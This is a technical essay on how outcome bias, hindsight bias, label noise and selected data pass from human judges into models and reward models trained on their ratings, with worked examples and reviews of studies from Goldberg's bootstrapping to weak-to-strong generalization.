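The covariance is positive if the judge believes that events tend to happen more often when q is higher. A judge who believes this and updates correctly has to raise the estimate.

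The objection is that the question was about the past. If someone asks what you expected last March, your answer shouldn't use information from April, and forecasters who use later information this way will overrate their own record. Dorst answers that this assumes people know exactly what they used to think. Where a written forecast exists, the objection clearly holds, because no one has to infer what the forecaster thought. In other cases the outcome may be useful evidence, but the formula shows only that estimates should rise, not that people raise them by the right amount. Hedden concedes that people may raise them too much or may be protecting their self-esteem.

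Neither argument justifies the ratings of the roulette gambles, because those participants had the exact odds and nobody could have known more. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are fair evidence when the decision-maker has information that the judge lacks, so they designed the experiment to exclude that possibility.

We can check whether a judge updates probability estimates correctly, because a judge who does can't expect the estimate to rise under every possible outcome. If the juror's estimate rises from 8% to 12.5% after a flood, it should fall to about 7.6% after a winter without one. Weighting the two new estimates by how likely each outcome was gives 0.08 × 12.5% + 0.92 × 7.6%, or about 8%, which is the original estimate.

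Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, collected figures that allow a rough version of this check. They showed 191 Dutch doctors four emergency cases with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none, and asked how likely a bad outcome had been. For a patient with chest pain, the average estimate was 49% with no outcome, 62% after a bad one and 38% after a good one. Weighted by the no-outcome estimate, the last two average 50%, almost exactly what correct updating requires. For a patient with abdominal pain, the estimates were 15% with no outcome, 32% after a bad one and 20% after a good one, and the weighted average was about 22%. Correct updating would not be expected to raise the estimate after both outcomes, as happened here, though the difference between 15% and 20% might be chance.

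### When luck averages out

A developer who trains a system on delayed judgments needs to know an action's average rating over all its possible results. Suppose an action has an uncertain result R, and judges rate it a + cR, where a and c are constants and c is positive. These ratings show outcome bias, because a sound decision gets a low rating whenever it is unlucky. But the average rating is a + cE(R), which depends only on the average result, so actions with better average results get better average ratings. The luck in any single rating is random error, which a developer with enough ratings can ignore.

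The result changes if judges punish bad outcomes more than they reward good ones. Consider a risky action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. On average it gains 9 − 5 = 4, which is better than a safe action that always gains 3. If judges count losses double, the risky action's average rating is 9 − 10 = −1, while the safe action still gets 3. A policy trained on these ratings will learn to choose the safe action, which gains 1 less on average. The ratings favor the safe action whenever judges count losses at more than 1.2 times their size.

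More ratings make the policy more likely to choose the wrong action. With ten ratings of the risky action, there is a 35% chance that none follows a loss. The action then looks excellent, and the policy makes the right choice by luck. With 100 ratings, the risky action looks better than the alternative only 12% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does. If the judges counted losses at their true size, it would look better 74% of the time with ten ratings and about 96% of the time with 1,000.

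All of this assumes that a loss of 50 is only five times as important as a gain of 10. For someone who would struggle to pay the rent after losing 50, the loss may well matter ten times as much as the gain, in which case −1 is the correct value and the policy is suitably careful. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the judges are expressing the user's real aversion to losses or blaming the adviser for bad luck.

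It isn't clear that judges usually do blame more than they credit. Measuring this requires ratings from people who saw no outcome, which Baron and Hershey, Caplan and colleagues, and Aiyer and colleagues did not collect. Plaum and colleagues did. The percentages of doctors who rated the care as adequate were:

| Case | Bad outcome | No outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
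| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the first two cases, the bad outcome lowered ratings more than the good one raised them. In the chest pain case, the good outcome had the larger effect, and in a fourth case, a headache that the doctors had handled very well, the outcome made no significant difference. The limits of the scale explain part of this pattern, because a rating that starts at 84% has little room to rise and one that starts at 8% has little room to fall. They can't fully explain the abdominal pain case, where the good outcome multiplied the odds of a favourable rating by about 1.4 and the bad one divided them by almost 7. Still, the chest pain case suggests that judges may be too forgiving when poor care happens to end well, and a policy trained on such ratings could learn to take bad risks.

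The rating scale can also distort the average. Suppose the judges are perfectly fair, but the lowest rating they can give is −10. The risky action then averages 9 − 1 = 8. It would still average 8 if the possible loss were 500 instead of 50, even though its true average would then be −41. Five-star ratings have the same problem, because a disappointing purchase and a disastrous one may both get one star.

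Another distortion comes from which outcomes people review. Baron and Hershey remark that nobody sets up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well. If fair judges rate every loss from the risky action but only half of the gains, their average rating is (4.5 − 5) / 0.55, or about −0.9, nearly what it would be if they rated every outcome and counted losses double. The juror's reasonable update causes a similar problem. A model trained on estimates from every winter would learn a flood risk of 8%, but if only floods lead to trials, it would learn 12.5%.

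People adjust their behaviour to the verdicts they expect, much as a trained policy adjusts to the judgments used to train it. According to Kamin and Rachlinski, the theory that lawsuits encourage the right amount of care has always assumed that courts' errors about risk are random. If courts consistently overestimate how foreseeable accidents were, people will spend too much on precautions. For example, a city with a true flood risk of 5% would pay $100,000 a year for an operator to avoid an average loss of $50,000.

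### Hiding the outcome, and other remedies

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to help much. In Kamin and Rachlinski's experiment, the judge reminded 25 of the 51 jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Fourteen of them (56%) held the city liable, as did 15 of the 26 who got no warning (58%). Asking people to try harder or paying them for unbiased answers worked no better in earlier studies that Kamin and Rachlinski review. Making people write down reasons other outcomes could have occurred reduced hindsight bias but didn't eliminate it.

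Writing about the decision itself is not enough to remove outcome bias. Van Sassen and colleagues had supervisors write feedback for each trainee and then score the trainee again, but the scores did not change significantly. About 97% of the points in the feedback concerned the trainee's reasoning rather than what happened to the patient, so a developer who reads judges' explanations to look for outcome bias could easily miss it. Drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a rating is more promising, as this reduced outcome bias in a 2016 study cited by Aiyer and colleagues.

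The surest way to stop an outcome from affecting a judgment is to hide it. In the study by Plaum and colleagues, 84% of the doctors who saw no outcome approved of the care, compared with 44% of those who saw a bad one. Hiding the outcome would be hard in court. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the accident, but jurors would probably guess that there had been one. A developer has more control. The shop can cut each chat off before the purchase and mix chats that ended well with chats that ended badly, so that raters can't infer the outcome from being asked for a rating.

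Hedden warns that hiding outcomes may be counterproductive, because it also hides evidence. Hiding the outcome from everyone would turn a delayed judgment back into a foresight judgment, which offers no protection against false claims by the adviser.

The shop could instead divide the work between two people. One would see the chat and everything the adviser knew at the time, including the specifications, and rate the advice without knowing what the customer bought or how it worked out. The other would record the result, preferably as facts and amounts of money, without assigning credit or blame. In the example of the risky action, the second person would write down 10 or −50, and the average would approach 4 over many records. Kamin and Rachlinski did not test their version of this split, so how much it helps in practice is unknown. The second person would also need to record purchases that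 went well as carefully as those that went badly, and to do so soon after the outcome, because people may later remember a month of television mainly by its worst evening and its last.

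## Why a trained predictor averages out random error and keeps bias

A developer builds a predictor from the shop's old chats by adjusting a model's weights until its outputs are as close as possible to the ratings customers gave after delivery. The usual measure of closeness is squared loss, which is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings, averaged over all the chats.

Suppose that many customers have rated the same chat x, and the model has to output a single number f for it. The expected loss is

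E[(y − f)² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f)².

The first term is the scatter of the ratings around their own average, and changing f has no effect on it. The second term disappears when f equals that average. So the best predictor outputs E[y | x], the average rating of cases like x. Each rating is the sum of the target quality u(x), the bias b(x) and a random error that averages zero, which gives

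E[y | x] = u(x) + b(x).

The random error averages out and the bias remains in full. The logistic loss that developers use for yes/no labels and comparisons has the same property, because the output that minimises it is the share of people who would say yes. A developer who minimises absolute differences gets the median rating instead. A few extreme ratings barely affect the median, but any error that most customers share shifts it.

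### How far more data helps

Suppose customers rate chats out of ten, and their ratings of one chat are 0.3 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The average of n independent ratings has an expected squared error of 0.3² + 2²/n, or 0.09 + 4/n.

| Ratings | Squared error from scatter | Squared error from bias | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.09 | 2.02 |
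| 10 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 44 | 0.091 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.0004 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

In a single rating, the bias makes up about 2% of the squared error, and someone reading the ratings would hardly notice it. After averaging more than about 44 ratings, the bias makes up over half of the squared error. Going from 1,000 ratings to 10,000 costs ten times as much and reduces the typical error by less than 0.01 points.

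Most real chats get only one rating, so the model has to pool ratings from similar chats. If a model with k adjustable weights can represent the average rating exactly, and the developer fits it by least squares to n ratings, the scatter adds about 4k/n to the squared error on the rated chats. With 100 weights, bias becomes the larger source of error after about 4,400 ratings instead of 44. Large neural networks don't follow this formula, but they also have to spread their data over many things they could learn.

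Developers usually test a predictor on ratings kept out of training, but this won't reveal the 0.3-point bias because those ratings contain it too. A predictor that exactly matches the customers' average rating gets a test loss of 4.00. One that output the true quality would get 4.09, and the developer would discard it as the worse model.

A bias can affect the reward model even if only some raters have it. In a hypothetical example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 20% of comparisons come from raters in a changed state, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of response. This shifts the average preference by 3 points. If two responses are equally good, a reward model that fits the data exactly scores the favoured one about 0.12 higher.

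### Yes/no labels that flip at random

Let h(x) be the true probability that a label is 1, for instance that the advice in chat x was good. Each label then flips with probability p, perhaps because customers sometimes press the wrong button. A recorded 1 is either a true 1 that stayed as it was or a true 0 that flipped, so

P(label = 1 | x) = (1 − p)h(x) + p(1 − h(x)) = p + (1 − 2p)h(x).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

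P(label = 1 | x) − ½ = (1 − 2p)(h(x) − ½).

When p is below ½, 1 − 2p is positive, so the two sides have the same sign. The answer more likely to be true is then also the more common label, so a model that picks the more common label makes the right choice. At p = ½ the labels contain no information, and above ½ the model learns the wrong answer everywhere.

Random label flips increase the amount of data needed. If the advice has a 60% chance of being good and 40% of labels flip, 52% of labels will be positive on average. It takes about 100 clean labels to put 60% two standard errors above one half, but about 2,500 labels to do the same for 52%. In general, flipping a fraction p of labels multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2p. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the data needed grows as 1/(1 − 2p)². That is about 2.8 times as much data at p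 = 0.2, 25 times at p = 0.4 and 2,500 times at p = 0.49.

In general, no algorithm can avoid the need for these extra labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, define the relative signal strength κ, which for two classes is the margin in the noisy labels divided by the true margin. They prove that in the worst case, the error due to having only n labels shrinks no faster than 1/(κ√n). When labels are flipped at random with probability p, κ is 1 − 2p, so p = 0.4 again requires 25 times as many labels. They also show that training on the labels as if they were all correct comes close to this limit.

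Random flips do cause a bias if the developer needs the probability itself, because they move predictions towards 50%. At p = 0.4, a true probability of 90% becomes 58%, and one of 10% becomes 42%. A developer who knows p can recover h(x) by subtracting p from the predicted probability and dividing the result by 1 − 2p. A developer who only wants to rank chats doesn't need this correction, provided that p is the same for all of them.

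### Correcting for known error rates

People often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Suppose customers mark bad advice as good 40% of the time, because they believed it, and mark good advice as bad 10% of the time. If h(x) is the probability that the advice in chat x was good, then the probability that the customer marks it as good is 0.4 + 0.5h(x), which is above one half whenever h(x) is above 0.2. Chats with h(x) between 0.2 and 0.5 will therefore mostly be marked as good, even though they probably contained bad advice.

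In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, published in 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to undo this by changing the loss. Let p₁ be the probability that a true 1 appears as a 0, and p₀ the probability that a true 0 appears as a 1. For a given prediction, let L₁ be the ordinary penalty if the true label is 1 and L₀ the penalty if it is 0. The corrected penalties are

- for a recorded 1: [(1 − p₀)L₁ − p₁L₀] / (1 − p₁ − p₀)
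- for a recorded 0: [(1 − p₁)L₀ − p₀L₁] / (1 − p₁ − p₀).

A model calls a chat good, and its ordinary penalty is 0 if that is right and 1 if it is wrong. With p₁ = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.4, the corrected penalty is −0.2 when the customer's label agrees and 1.8 when it doesn't. If the advice was good, customers agree 90% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0. If it was bad, they agree 40% of the time, and the average is 0.4 × (−0.2) + 0.6 × 1.8 = 1. In both cases the average equals the penalty the model would have received with correct labels.

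The individual penalties are larger than the originals, so they also vary more. Natarajan and colleagues prove an error bound with a factor of 1/(1 − p₁ − p₀), which is 5 when both rates are 0.4. In their experiments on artificial data, the method reached more than 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. They chose the error rates for these experiments by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping those that worked best on held-out data, instead of giving the method the true rates.

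The correction assumes that the error rates depend only on the true label. In the shop, this would mean that customers believe 40% of all bad advice, regardless of its content. But a false claim about resolution might fool nearly everyone, while few would believe that a television weighs 200 grams. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a corrected loss for errors that vary from case to case, but using it requires knowing the error rates for each case.

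Noisy labels alone can't supply those rates. Suppose 70% of customers say a certain kind of chat gave good advice. The advice might be good 70% of the time, with no customers mistaken. It might also be good every time, with 30% of customers wrong about it, or bad every time, with 70% wrong. Each possibility produces the same labels, and collecting more would only measure the 70% more exactly. Im and Grigas (2023) prove a general version of this in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*. Without clean labels or strong assumptions, every learning method is, in the worst case, left with an error proportional to the amount of noise, however much data it has.

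Even if the flip rate varies between chats, the more common label is still right in every chat as long as the rate stays below one half and is the same for good and bad advice within each chat. The unavoidable error in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues comes from cases where the most common label is wrong. If those are 5% of cases, a model that predicts the most common label will have an error rate about 5 percentage points higher than the best possible model. Even a learner that could identify these cases could do no better in the worst case than guess, which for two classes means getting half of them wrong.

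### Experiments with wrong labels

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration that neural networks can cope with noise. The researchers trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, adding up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. At the highest noise level, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with about 10 by chance, yet the best network classified 91% of test images correctly. With ten random labels for each clean one, a larger network correctly classified 85% of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

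The result fits the theory, because the random labels spread evenly over ten digits and leave the right digit with slightly more labels than each wrong one. The theory also roughly predicts how much more data is needed as random labels are added. When the number of random labels per clean one rises from ten to 50, the right digit's lead over each wrong one falls from 1/11 to 1/51 of the labels, so training should need (51/11)², or about 21.5, times as many labels. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 22,000 labels in the first case (2,000 of them clean) and 510,000 in the second (10,000 clean), which is 23 times as many.

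They also made some wrong labels more common than others, which hardly affected accuracy until the most common wrong label appeared almost as often as the right one. But in all of these experiments, the errors depended at most on which digit an image showed, not on how it looked. A sloppy 7 was no more likely than a neat one to be mislabeled as a 1. The test also counted only the network's top answer, which can be right even when the network gives it far too low a probability.

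Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, given unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy under evenly spread noise if the share of wrong labels is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong.

Human mistakes are not spread evenly. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to sort 50,000 small photographs into ten categories, with three workers labeling each photograph. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, the vote would have been wrong only about 6% of the time. On a harder task with 100 categories, Wei and colleagues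 found that the most common label for some categories, including streetcars and pine trees, was wrong, so a model that learned those labels perfectly would misname most streetcars.

Even when many labels are wrong, the most common label may be wrong for only a few images. Wei and colleagues also made a deliberately bad set of labels for the ten-category task by using a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40% of the labels wrong. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label was wrong for at most about 4% of these images. They used the bad labels, without any correction, to train a simple linear classifier on the internal features of an image model that had already learned from unlabelled pictures, and it reached 95.7% accuracy. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn, because labels with 40% scattered errors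 can be better than labels with 5% errors that all fall on the same kind of case.

### When a model memorises the noise

The conditional-mean result describes the best predictor with unlimited data. A large network trained on limited data can fit every label, including the wrong ones, in which case it doesn't average out the random error.

A model that copies the label of the most similar training case averages out none of the random error. If the true answers are clear-cut and 20% of the labels are wrong at random, it will be wrong about 20% of the time. More data gives it a more similar case to copy, but that case's label is just as likely to be wrong. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports a milder form of this in neural networks that fit all their training labels. Their test error rises with the noise and levels off above the best achievable value as training data is added.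 *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) also describes test error rising almost in proportion to the share of wrong labels, but finds that the effect fades as the number of input features increases.

Language models can lose a lot of accuracy too. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) took three fairly small and old models and trained them to tell positive reviews from negative ones after flipping some of the labels. Their accuracy on the task was as follows:

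| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion parameters) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

With unlimited data, none of these flip rates should change which answer a model picks. The losses at 40% come from finite data and from how the models fit it. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% of labels flipped than with clean labels, which suggests that differences of a point or two mean little. Adding typing errors to the reviews, instead of changing the labels, had almost no effect.

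A model can memorise errors without losing what it has learned. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. About 4,000 steps into training, the model gave the right sum for nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although it had never been shown the right answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to reproduce the wrong answers, and by the end of training it gave almost all of them while still solving new problems correctly. When Du and colleagues read out the model's intermediate results on the mislabelled problems, they often found the right first digit in a middle layer, and the memorised digit replaced it only at the end of the computation.

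This suggests stopping training early, before the model memorises the noise, but models don't always learn the correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. At the start of training, the networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than right ones. The same happened with handwritten digits when every training step used the whole dataset. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, some networks had still learned the rule internally. Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect accuracy from a network whose ordinary output was full of memorised errors by keeping only the strongest repeating pattern in each neuron's weights. That filter relies on knowing what a correct solution to this kind of arithmetic looks like. A more general method for separating the rule from the memorised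 errors helped less.

A model learns a bias more easily than it memorises random errors. If customers believe any claim that includes a precise number, the model can reproduce their mistake with one rule, which also applies to new chats. To reproduce 1,000 unrelated mistakes, it has to store something about each case. Stopping training early or using a simpler model can therefore keep random mistakes out while leaving a simple bias in place.

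### How random error turns into bias

So far we have assumed that random error averages zero in the training data. Several ordinary ways of collecting judgments violate this assumption, even if the judges are unbiased.

A rating scale with a maximum can turn random error into bias. Suppose a customer's private opinion of an excellent chat is the true value of 4.8 stars plus a random error with a standard deviation of one star, and the form records anything above 5 as 5. The form then records low errors in full but cuts most high errors down to 0.2 stars. If the opinions follow a bell curve, the average recorded rating is 4.49. For a chat with a true value of 3 stars, the average recorded rating is still 3, because the scale cuts off equal amounts at both ends.

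The loss also depends on how much people disagree. Suppose a slightly worse chat has a true value of 4.6, and opinions of it have a standard deviation of only half a star. Its average recorded rating is 4.54, which puts it above the better chat, and collecting more ratings will not correct the order. A predictor trained on these ratings learns to mark down excellent advice that people find hard to judge. A longer scale would help, as would a statistical model that treats a 5 as "5 or more".

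Comparisons avoid the ceiling but have a similar problem when some items are harder to judge. A reward model turns the share of people who prefer one answer into a gap between two scores. Suppose answer A should score 2 points above a standard answer and B should score 1 point above it. With careful judges, A beats the standard answer 88% of the time and B beats it 73% of the time. But A is long and technical, and judges mix up the two answers in 30% of its comparisons. A then wins only 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.88, or about 65%, of the time, which gives it a lead of only 0.63 points. If the data contain no direct comparisons of A with B, the reward model will rank B higher.

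Nobody in this example is prejudiced against technical answers, and each mistake is random. But mistakes push win rates towards 50%, and they push A's further. The same mistakes would make a bad technical answer look better, because its win rate would rise towards 50%. To correct for this, a developer needs to know how reliable the comparisons are for different kinds of answers, which takes repeated judgments or a set of pairs with trusted labels.

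### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

The shop has no outcomes for customers who bought nothing. Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective-labels problem, and bail is a standard example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court then finds out whether released defendants come back for trial, but not whether jailed defendants would have.

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Half of them have a 10% chance of failing to appear in court and the other half have a 50% chance, so the average risk is 30%. The judge also sees things that aren't in the file, such as whether relatives have come to offer support, and uses them to release 400 of the safer defendants and 100 of the riskier ones. Of these 500 people, 40 + 50 = 90 fail to appear, or 18%. A model trained on these outcomes will predict an 18% risk for any defendant with this record.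 If the court then follows the model and releases all of them, 30% will fail to appear.

Over all 1,000 defendants, the difference between a person's own risk and 30% averages zero and can't be predicted from the file, so it is random error by the definitions used here. Among the people the judge released, the difference averages −12 percentage points, so selection has turned it into a bias. Even ten million records from the same judge would still give an estimate of 18% instead of 30%.

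Without further assumptions, the data only limit the true rate to a range. If none of the 500 jailed defendants would have missed their trial, the overall rate would be 9%, and if all of them would have, it would be 59%. A more lenient judge narrows the range. Suppose one releases all 500 of the safer defendants and 400 of the riskier ones. Then 50 + 200 = 250 of the 900 miss their trial, and the true rate must be between 25% and 35%. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, the lenient judge's records are useful for checking a model trained on the strict judge's decisions.

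In the shop, customers who distrusted a recommendation often bought nothing, so the ratings after delivery come mainly from people who had some reason to trust it. Unlike a court, the shop can reasonably experiment. In a small share of chats, it could choose at random which of several suitable televisions to recommend and record the probability of each choice. If it recommended a television with probability 5%, each result from that recommendation would count 20 times, to stand in for the chats in which it recommended something else. The weighted average is free of bias from the shop's own choice of recommendation, but it is noisy because a few customers carry a lot of weight. The experiment also yields no ratings from customers who still decline to buy, so for them the shop needs another source of information, such as checking the specifications itself.

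### Training on events instead of opinions

A developer can remove most human judgment from the labels by training a model to forecast events. For example, the model reads what people knew in March about whether a central bank would cut interest rates by June, and gives the probability of a cut. Training compares that probability with what happened, recorded as 1 or 0. Here u(x) is the probability of the event given the information in x, and the random error is the outcome minus u(x), which is due to luck. If u(x) is 0.7, the error is +0.3 in seven cases out of ten and −0.7 in the other three, so it averages zero.

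Squared loss again has its minimum at the right answer. In forecasting it goes by the name of the Brier score, and its expected value for a forecast f is

u(x)(1 − u(x)) + (f − u(x))².

For an event with a 70% chance, the first term is 0.21. A forecaster who says 75% adds 0.0025 to it, so luck contributes 84 times as much to the score as the mistake does. It takes about 1,300 such events to distinguish that forecaster from one who says 70% with a gap of two standard errors.

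Those events also have to be independent, and many aren't. A surprise election result can settle dozens of questions at once. If the luck in every pair of the 1,300 questions has a correlation of 0.01, they are equivalent to about 93 independent questions, by the formula for the effective number of judges. Memorisation is also a particular danger here because each event happens only once. A model that memorises each outcome will learn to give probabilities near 0 or 1, even when the right probability was 70%.

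Luck averages out over enough separate events, unlike a bias that people share. The remaining error comes mostly from how the developer builds the dataset. For example, a developer might have 100 questions asking whether something will happen within four years, each with a 40% chance, spread evenly over the period. After one year, about ten have an answer, and all of those answers are yes, because no question can be answered "no" before its deadline. A model trained on the answered questions would learn that such events always happen. Using only questions whose deadline has passed avoids this, but it requires waiting four years.

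Information from after the event can also slip into the input. If a web page dated March includes a sentence someone added in July, the model can score well by finding such sentences, but will do worse on questions about the real future. This resembles hindsight bias, but developers can prevent it by using only text they saved before the event. Someone still has to decide how each question turned out. This is easy for an interest-rate cut, but deciding whether a customer received good advice requires another person's judgment, and the labels will again contain the errors in that judgment.

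## What a model copies from the judge it learns from

Long before chatbots, psychologists removed random error from a judge's ratings by fitting a formula to predict them, then using the formula instead of the judge. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' scores on a personality questionnaire. Every patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or the milder category then called neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

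The questionnaire gives 11 scores. For each psychologist, Goldberg chose 11 weights to bring the weighted sum of a patient's scores as close as possible to that psychologist's rating. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the formulas averaged 0.31. Twenty-five of the 29 formulas did better than the psychologist they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to only 123 patients and tested them on the other 738, the formulas did better in 79% of the comparisons.

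### How a copy can beat the original

The lens-model equation, which psychologists worked out in the 1960s, explains this result. Rescale the ratings and the diagnoses so that each has a standard deviation of 1, and split each into the part that a weighted sum of the test scores predicts and a leftover part:

rating = Rₛ L + √(1 − Rₛ²) M

diagnosis = Rₑ D + √(1 − Rₑ²) N.

L and D are the weighted sums and M and N are the leftovers, all with a standard deviation of 1. Rₛ measures how closely the judge sticks to a fixed set of weights. Rₑ measures how well any weighted sum of these scores can predict the diagnosis. The leftovers from a least-squares fit have no correlation with the test scores, and therefore none with L or D. Multiplying out the correlation between rating and diagnosis thus leaves only two terms:

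r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²).

G is the correlation between L and D, and shows whether the judge uses the right weights. C is the correlation between the leftovers, and is positive if the judge has some skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two high scores together mean more than either alone.

The formula that imitates the judge outputs only L, so its correlation with the diagnosis is G × Rₑ. Replacing the judge with the formula adds G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) to the correlation, because the judge's inconsistency is gone, but removes the term containing C. G stays the same, so if a psychologist puts too much weight on one score, the formula does too.

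Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists and fitted a formula to the average:

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weighting (G) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Best possible weighted sum (Rₑ) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Gain from removing inconsistency | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Loss of skill outside the weighted sum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Correlation of ratings with diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.35 |
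| Correlation of formula with diagnosis | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging the psychologists' judgments had already cancelled most of their random error, so a formula that imitated the average could improve only about half as much by removing the rest. The formula still left out any skill that the weighted sum didn't capture, and it did slightly worse than the average.

The best weighted sum, which Goldberg fitted directly to the diagnoses, correlated 0.46 with them. A model of 29 experts' pooled judgments reached only 0.33, and almost all of the gap comes from weights that were still wrong after averaging. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share misconceptions about what the information is worth, a model of them will reproduce their poor strategy.

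### Applying the wrong rule every time

Later studies mostly confirm that such models help, but only slightly. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies with 1,110 models of judges, covering 52 tasks from medicine to weather forecasting. Replacing the judge with the model raised the correlation with the right answer by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts, but the confidence interval for experts is −0.07 to 0.10, so the average expert may gain nothing. Kaufmann and Wittmann count the model as better than the judge on 42 tasks, though in several of these the difference rounds to 0.00.

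The models did worst in one study where judges estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests, scoring 0.14 to 0.19 below the judges, though in another study of the same task they scored 0.05 above them. The lens-model equation implies that the judges who beat their models must have had some skill that the weighted sums missed.

Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, reviewed 11 comparisons between judges and models built from their judgments. The models won eight, lost one and tied two. They lost in a comparison from the Israeli army, where 116 interviewers rated conscripts' chances of success, defined as staying out of disciplinary trouble. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with success, against 0.216 for the models. The interviewers gave higher ratings to conscripts who seemed independent, and the models applied this preference consistently, though Armstrong sees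 no reason why independence should keep a soldier out of trouble.

In an older example, from 1917, experts rated 500 ears of corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a formula fitted to a typical expert followed the ratings closely. But the formula correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Someone had to measure the harvest to find this error, because neither the experts' agreement nor the formula's close fit revealed it.

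Random error can protect people from a bias. Armstrong argues that academic reviewers are prejudiced against surprising findings, and that researchers with such findings should hope for inconsistent reviewers. Suppose erratic reviewing gives a surprising paper a 20% chance of acceptance at each journal. After five attempts, its chance of publication is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five journals used the same model of a typical reviewer, all five would reject it.

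### Same error rate, different errors

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI ran a modern version of this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a language model as the judge. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered. For example, if the small model scores 60% and the student scores 75%, but the student would have scored 90% with correct labels, it has recovered half the gap.

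On a set of language tasks, students based on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, typically recovered about half the performance gap between GPT-4 and their far weaker supervisor. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is a reward model's job.

An appendix to the paper reports an experiment on how the pattern of a supervisor's errors affects the student. The student was a linear classifier that classified proposed answers to science questions, using numerical features computed by a language model. The supervisor used only some of those features, so the student could reproduce its answers exactly. The student did hardly any better than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which is a sign of copying. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student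 agrees with it 90% of the time, the two must share a wrong answer on at least 20% of the questions.

Burns and colleagues then made another set of labels by randomly flipping correct labels until the set was as inaccurate as the supervisor's labels. A student trained on this set became much more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student trained on these was about as accurate as the supervisor's original labels. It had removed the random error and kept the bias, as the conditional-mean result in the previous section predicts.

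They also made several sets of labels for the language tasks, all with the same error rate. One set had its errors on random examples, another on the longest prompts and another on the shortest. Other sets had errors on the examples where a well-trained large model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. Students' results varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors on long prompts very quickly, but when the errors were random, they often kept improving throughout training.

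In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak supervisor's opinion to every prompt, so the student only had to repeat it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%. The student was the same size and the labels were no less accurate, but the supervisor's mistakes had become the easiest thing to learn from the prompt.

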